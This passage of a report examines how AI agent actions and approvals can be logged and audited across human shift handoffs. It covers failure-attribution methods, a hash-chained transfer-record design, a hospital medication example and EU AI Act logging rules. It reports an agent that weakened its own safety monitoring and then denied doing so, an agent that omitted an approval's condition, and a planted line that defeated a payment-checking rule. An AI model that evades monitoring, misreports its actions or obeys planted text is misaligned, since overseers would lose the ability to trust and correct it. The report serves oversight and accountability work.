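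Even there, none of the agent's tools recorded approvals, so the permission existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Priya's approval was also only a sentence. Software may have no reliable way to find an approval, even when the log contains it and its condition.

These recordings came from laboratory tests, so they are weak evidence of what companies log. Commercial tracing tools generally record times better. Shah and Kathrotia report that OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, stores timestamps and identifies each tool call. It doesn't record which instructions compaction dropped or how many times an agent has used an approval.

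Nobody seems to have surveyed how many deployed agents keep a record of approvals. *Auditable Agents* (2026) offers the closest evidence, reporting that current traces rarely represent retries, approvals or handoffs between agents as identifiable phases. It describes an agent that searches customer records and then emails someone. The agent's log omits that a policy check blocked the first version and that a person approved the second, so an investigator wouldn't know there was an approver to question.

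Timestamps matter at a shift change because an approval may need to expire. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated a rule that consent to export data lasts 24 hours, using timed logs they wrote themselves. The software allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. A similar rule could end Priya's approval at five o'clock if the log recorded when she gave it.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

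A complete log may still be too long for anyone to find the mistake in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive error in logs of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers gave a model the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half of the remaining log contained the error.

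The best of these methods found the exact step in 14.2 per cent of cases, a figure that Shah and Kathrotia still cite. That is little better than guessing. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that choosing a step at random succeeds about 16 per cent of the time on the shorter logs in the collection and 6 per cent on the longer ones.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to map how each step drew on earlier ones, then trace suspected errors back to their sources and forward to their effects. This method identified the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent of the collection's 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. The step result seems to be the best published for the whole set. When Deng and colleagues reran the three early methods with models from 2026, the best found the exact step in 37.5 per cent of failures, so much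 of the improvement probably came from better models.

Long logs remain difficult. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using Anthropic's Opus-5, reports 55.2 per cent on the collection's shorter logs, which average about 9 steps, but only 29.3 per cent on the rest, which average about 52. An agent working through a night shift could easily take more steps than that.

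Methods for locating errors look far more accurate in tests with planted errors. Jin and colleagues trained software to locate errors from a language model's internal signals, while *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simpler program on the words in each step. The table gives the share of failures in which each method found the exact step.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
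|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 91.4% | 27.0–45.4% |

The natural failures came from different collections, so readers can't use the right-hand column to rank the methods. Log length explains some of the drop. Duan and colleagues' planted errors were in logs averaging about 6 entries, while their natural failures were in logs averaging about 27. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones. A method that finds nearly every planted error can still miss most natural ones.

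Records of who passed work to whom seem to help reconstruct what happened. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces it back through the points where one software agent passed work to another. Its method was slightly more accurate than the best of ten competitors and processed 66 to 90 per cent less text.

These tools are more useful for showing an investigator where to start reading than for deciding which step caused the failure. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in about 72 per cent of failures. None of the studies involved a change of human supervisor. If the real error happened at 4.40, the software picked a step at 5.10, and the shift changed in between, the software would point to the wrong person's shift.

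### Recording every transfer of state

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever an agent's information moves between four places: the model's context window, the full session history, long-term memory, and the outside world of files and websites. The records would cover eight kinds of transfer, including reading a web page, compaction, saving a note to memory, running a command, undoing a change, and delegating a task to another agent.

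Each record has six groups of fields:

1. The kind of transfer, the session and step, the time, and a fingerprint of the previous record.
2. Who or what acted, who is responsible, and which approval applies, including how many times the agent has used it.
3. The pieces of information that went in, labelled by how trustworthy and how sensitive they are.
4. The pieces that came out, with the same labels and a pointer to the full text.
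5. The checks the software ran, their results, and any user instructions still in force.
6. For actions and reversals, the saved versions of the files, conversation and memory involved.

Counting how many times an agent uses an approval could matter at a shift change. Suppose Priya approves one server restart at 4.50, but the agent crashes partway through. When it resumes at 5.10, during Tom's shift, it restarts the server again under the same approval. The count would show that the agent had used Priya's approval twice.

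The input and output fields let an investigator work backward from the rollback to the briefing Tom relied on, then to the note the briefing came from, and then to Priya's message with its condition.

The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code that software calculates from a record's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone later edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in record 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate the hash stored in every later record.

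A company that controls the storage could do that, and Shah and Kathrotia exclude this threat from their design. One remedy is to store the latest hash where the company can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish hashes on a public ledger. Hashes also can't prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

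The harness has to write the records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of an agent that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A model can also misreport by omission. The agent in the payments outage wrote "Rollback approved by Priya" but left out the condition attached to the approval.

The harness can also be fooled if it relies on any text that passes through it. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged payments to anyone absent from earlier account data. One planted line listing the attacker as a known payee defeated the rule in 94 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack failed when the software relied only on the results of lookups the agent had actually made.

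Ordinary code can check whether an order number is still present after compaction, but recognising a reworded instruction takes a language model, which can make mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia would keep that model's prompt and answer so that a person could review its judgement later.

### The test on 240 runs

To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and ran 240 multi-step sequences through it. Half were normal, and the other half contained planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs of each. These included an instruction lost in compaction and an old approval reused after the agent's work had been rolled back.

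| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers also removed groups of fields to see which mattered. The share of faulty steps found fell from 98.3 per cent to 48.3 per cent without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0 per cent without the approvals and saved versions, and to 83.3 per cent without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

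The figures are impressive, but the test strongly favoured the design. The same people chose the faults and the fields, and the faults closely match the failures the fields are meant to expose. The comparison logs could not have detected some of these faults. The test produced no false alarms, but with only 120 normal runs, the true rate could still be 2 or 3 per cent.

The gap between planted and natural errors is another reason to expect worse results at work. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing with live models in real systems. The test also didn't involve people taking over work, so the design's value at a handoff is an inference. The result from removing fields is the most persuasive, because a bad action is hard to trace to its source, in a test or at work, if nothing links one step to the next.

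### A sample record for the blood-thinner handoff

The same approach could be applied to the invented patient whose summary left out the hold on his blood thinner. A record of that morning might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 12.50 a.m. | Night doctor stops the drug | Order number, her name, and her condition for restarting: a radiologist has read the scan |
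| 7.40 a.m. | Software gathers records for the summary | List of everything sent to the model, including the stop order |
| 7.41 a.m. | Model writes the summary | Model version, full text, and a check: one hold in the records, none in the summary |
| 8.00 a.m. | Day doctor accepts the patient | Both doctors' names, and that the night doctor never opened the summary |
| 8.25 a.m. | Day doctor opens the summary | The version displayed, and that he did not open the order history |
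| 8.30 a.m. | Day doctor orders a dose | Order number, his name, and that no radiologist had reported on the scan |

The entries for 7.40 and 7.41 resemble Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records. The format of those records doesn't cover which pages the doctors opened or when one doctor accepted the patient from the other, so the hospital's own systems would have to supply those entries.

The full record shows that the model received the hold but left it out, and that a check detected the omission 49 minutes before the day doctor ordered the dose. The hospital or its vendor would have to explain why the software warned nobody. If the stop order had been missing from the 7.40 list, reviewers would look instead at whoever decided which records the model receives. If they had only the last entry, they would start with the day doctor.

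The record would not show why the night doctor didn't open the summary (she may have been with another patient until eight) or whether she mentioned the hold aloud as she left.

In the version of the case where a cardiologist only suggests restarting the drug, the record would need one more entry that names the cardiologist. It would also carry an authority label, like those tested on agent memories, to show that the suggestion did not authorise anyone to restart the drug.

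The 7.41 check could do more good if it ran before the error rather than after it. Software could hold back a summary that omits an active hold, or warn both doctors about the omission. This wouldn't require the difficult search for omissions that the checking models failed at, because ordinary code can look for the stop order's number. The check would miss a hold that two doctors agreed on by phone and never entered.

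### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require some logging, but like Article 14, this requirement will apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring.

- **Article 12** requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use.
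- **Article 19**, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep any logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Article 26** puts the same duty on the organisation using the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that this organisation must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell workers before using it in their workplace.

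None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Article 14 does. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. A system already on the market by its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought a high-risk handoff tool in early 2028 could use it for years without having to keep these logs.

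Many on-call agents and summary tools may never be covered by the rules for high-risk systems. Being a safety component is one way a system can count as high-risk, but the new regulation excludes systems meant only for user assistance, service efficiency or automation from that category. A vendor could plausibly describe a handoff summary that way.

Article 12 also doesn't mention approvals or handoffs. It requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only when a system does remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints and who owned the final decision. Those records would be valuable after a bad handoff, but requiring them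 is one reading of the law, and its text doesn't mention them.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough if a patient complains in the seventh month. A company may also struggle to produce the logs it has kept. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover a particular AI system.

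Someone also has to combine the logs from different products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that responsibility to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. If a hospital buys a scribe from one company and a summary tool from another, the hospital may well be that operator.

### Objections to keeping more records

The objection that logging takes too much storage or time is the easiest to answer. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte, and most records took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. If each of the 327,000 handover documents in the Taipei study had produced ten such records, three months of records would take up less than two gigabytes. Storing the full text takes additional space, and screenshots take far more, up to gigabytes for a single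 long run. Even so, most hospitals could afford to log their text summaries.

A more serious worry is that nobody will read the logs. Automatic alerts don't solve this if they are usually wrong. In Kekatos and colleagues' banking tests, the basic rules flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Like a flight recorder, a log can still be useful if people open it only after an error. But a recurring fault will stay hidden unless someone is assigned to sample the logs and has the authority to act on what they find.

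Detailed logs also make it easier to watch staff. The sample record shows that the night doctor never opened a summary, and a similar one could show that a nurse confirmed a report in 12 seconds. Managers might use such figures to discipline people without asking whether they had time to do better. Staff who expected this might open every page and leave it on the screen without reading it, which would make the log misleading.

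*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limits on what organisations may use logs for, who may see them and how long they are kept, and a way to extract only what a particular dispute requires. These limits seem essential. The Taipei logs showed how quickly nurses confirmed reports, even though they contained no nurse identifiers. A hospital could monitor its software with anonymous figures like these and open named records only after an incident.

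Patients also have reason to object, because a log that keeps every prompt becomes a second copy of their medical records. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing sensitive identifiers as hashes made with a secret key and keeping the full text separately, with restricted access. This reduces exposure, but someone still has to decide when to delete the text. After that, the hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine but can't show what the text contained.

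The hardest objection is that better records may only make it easier to blame someone. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish finding the technical cause of a failure from deciding who is legally or organisationally responsible. A record of clicks will tend to show most about the people who clicked, and may omit whoever chose the model or cut the time for handoffs.

A hospital can reduce this bias by logging its own decisions in the same place, such as who changed the summary tool's settings and who received reports of missing medications. It can also show the night and day doctors a list of active holds and unfinished approvals from the record at the eight o'clock handoff, so they can correct it while both are still in the building.
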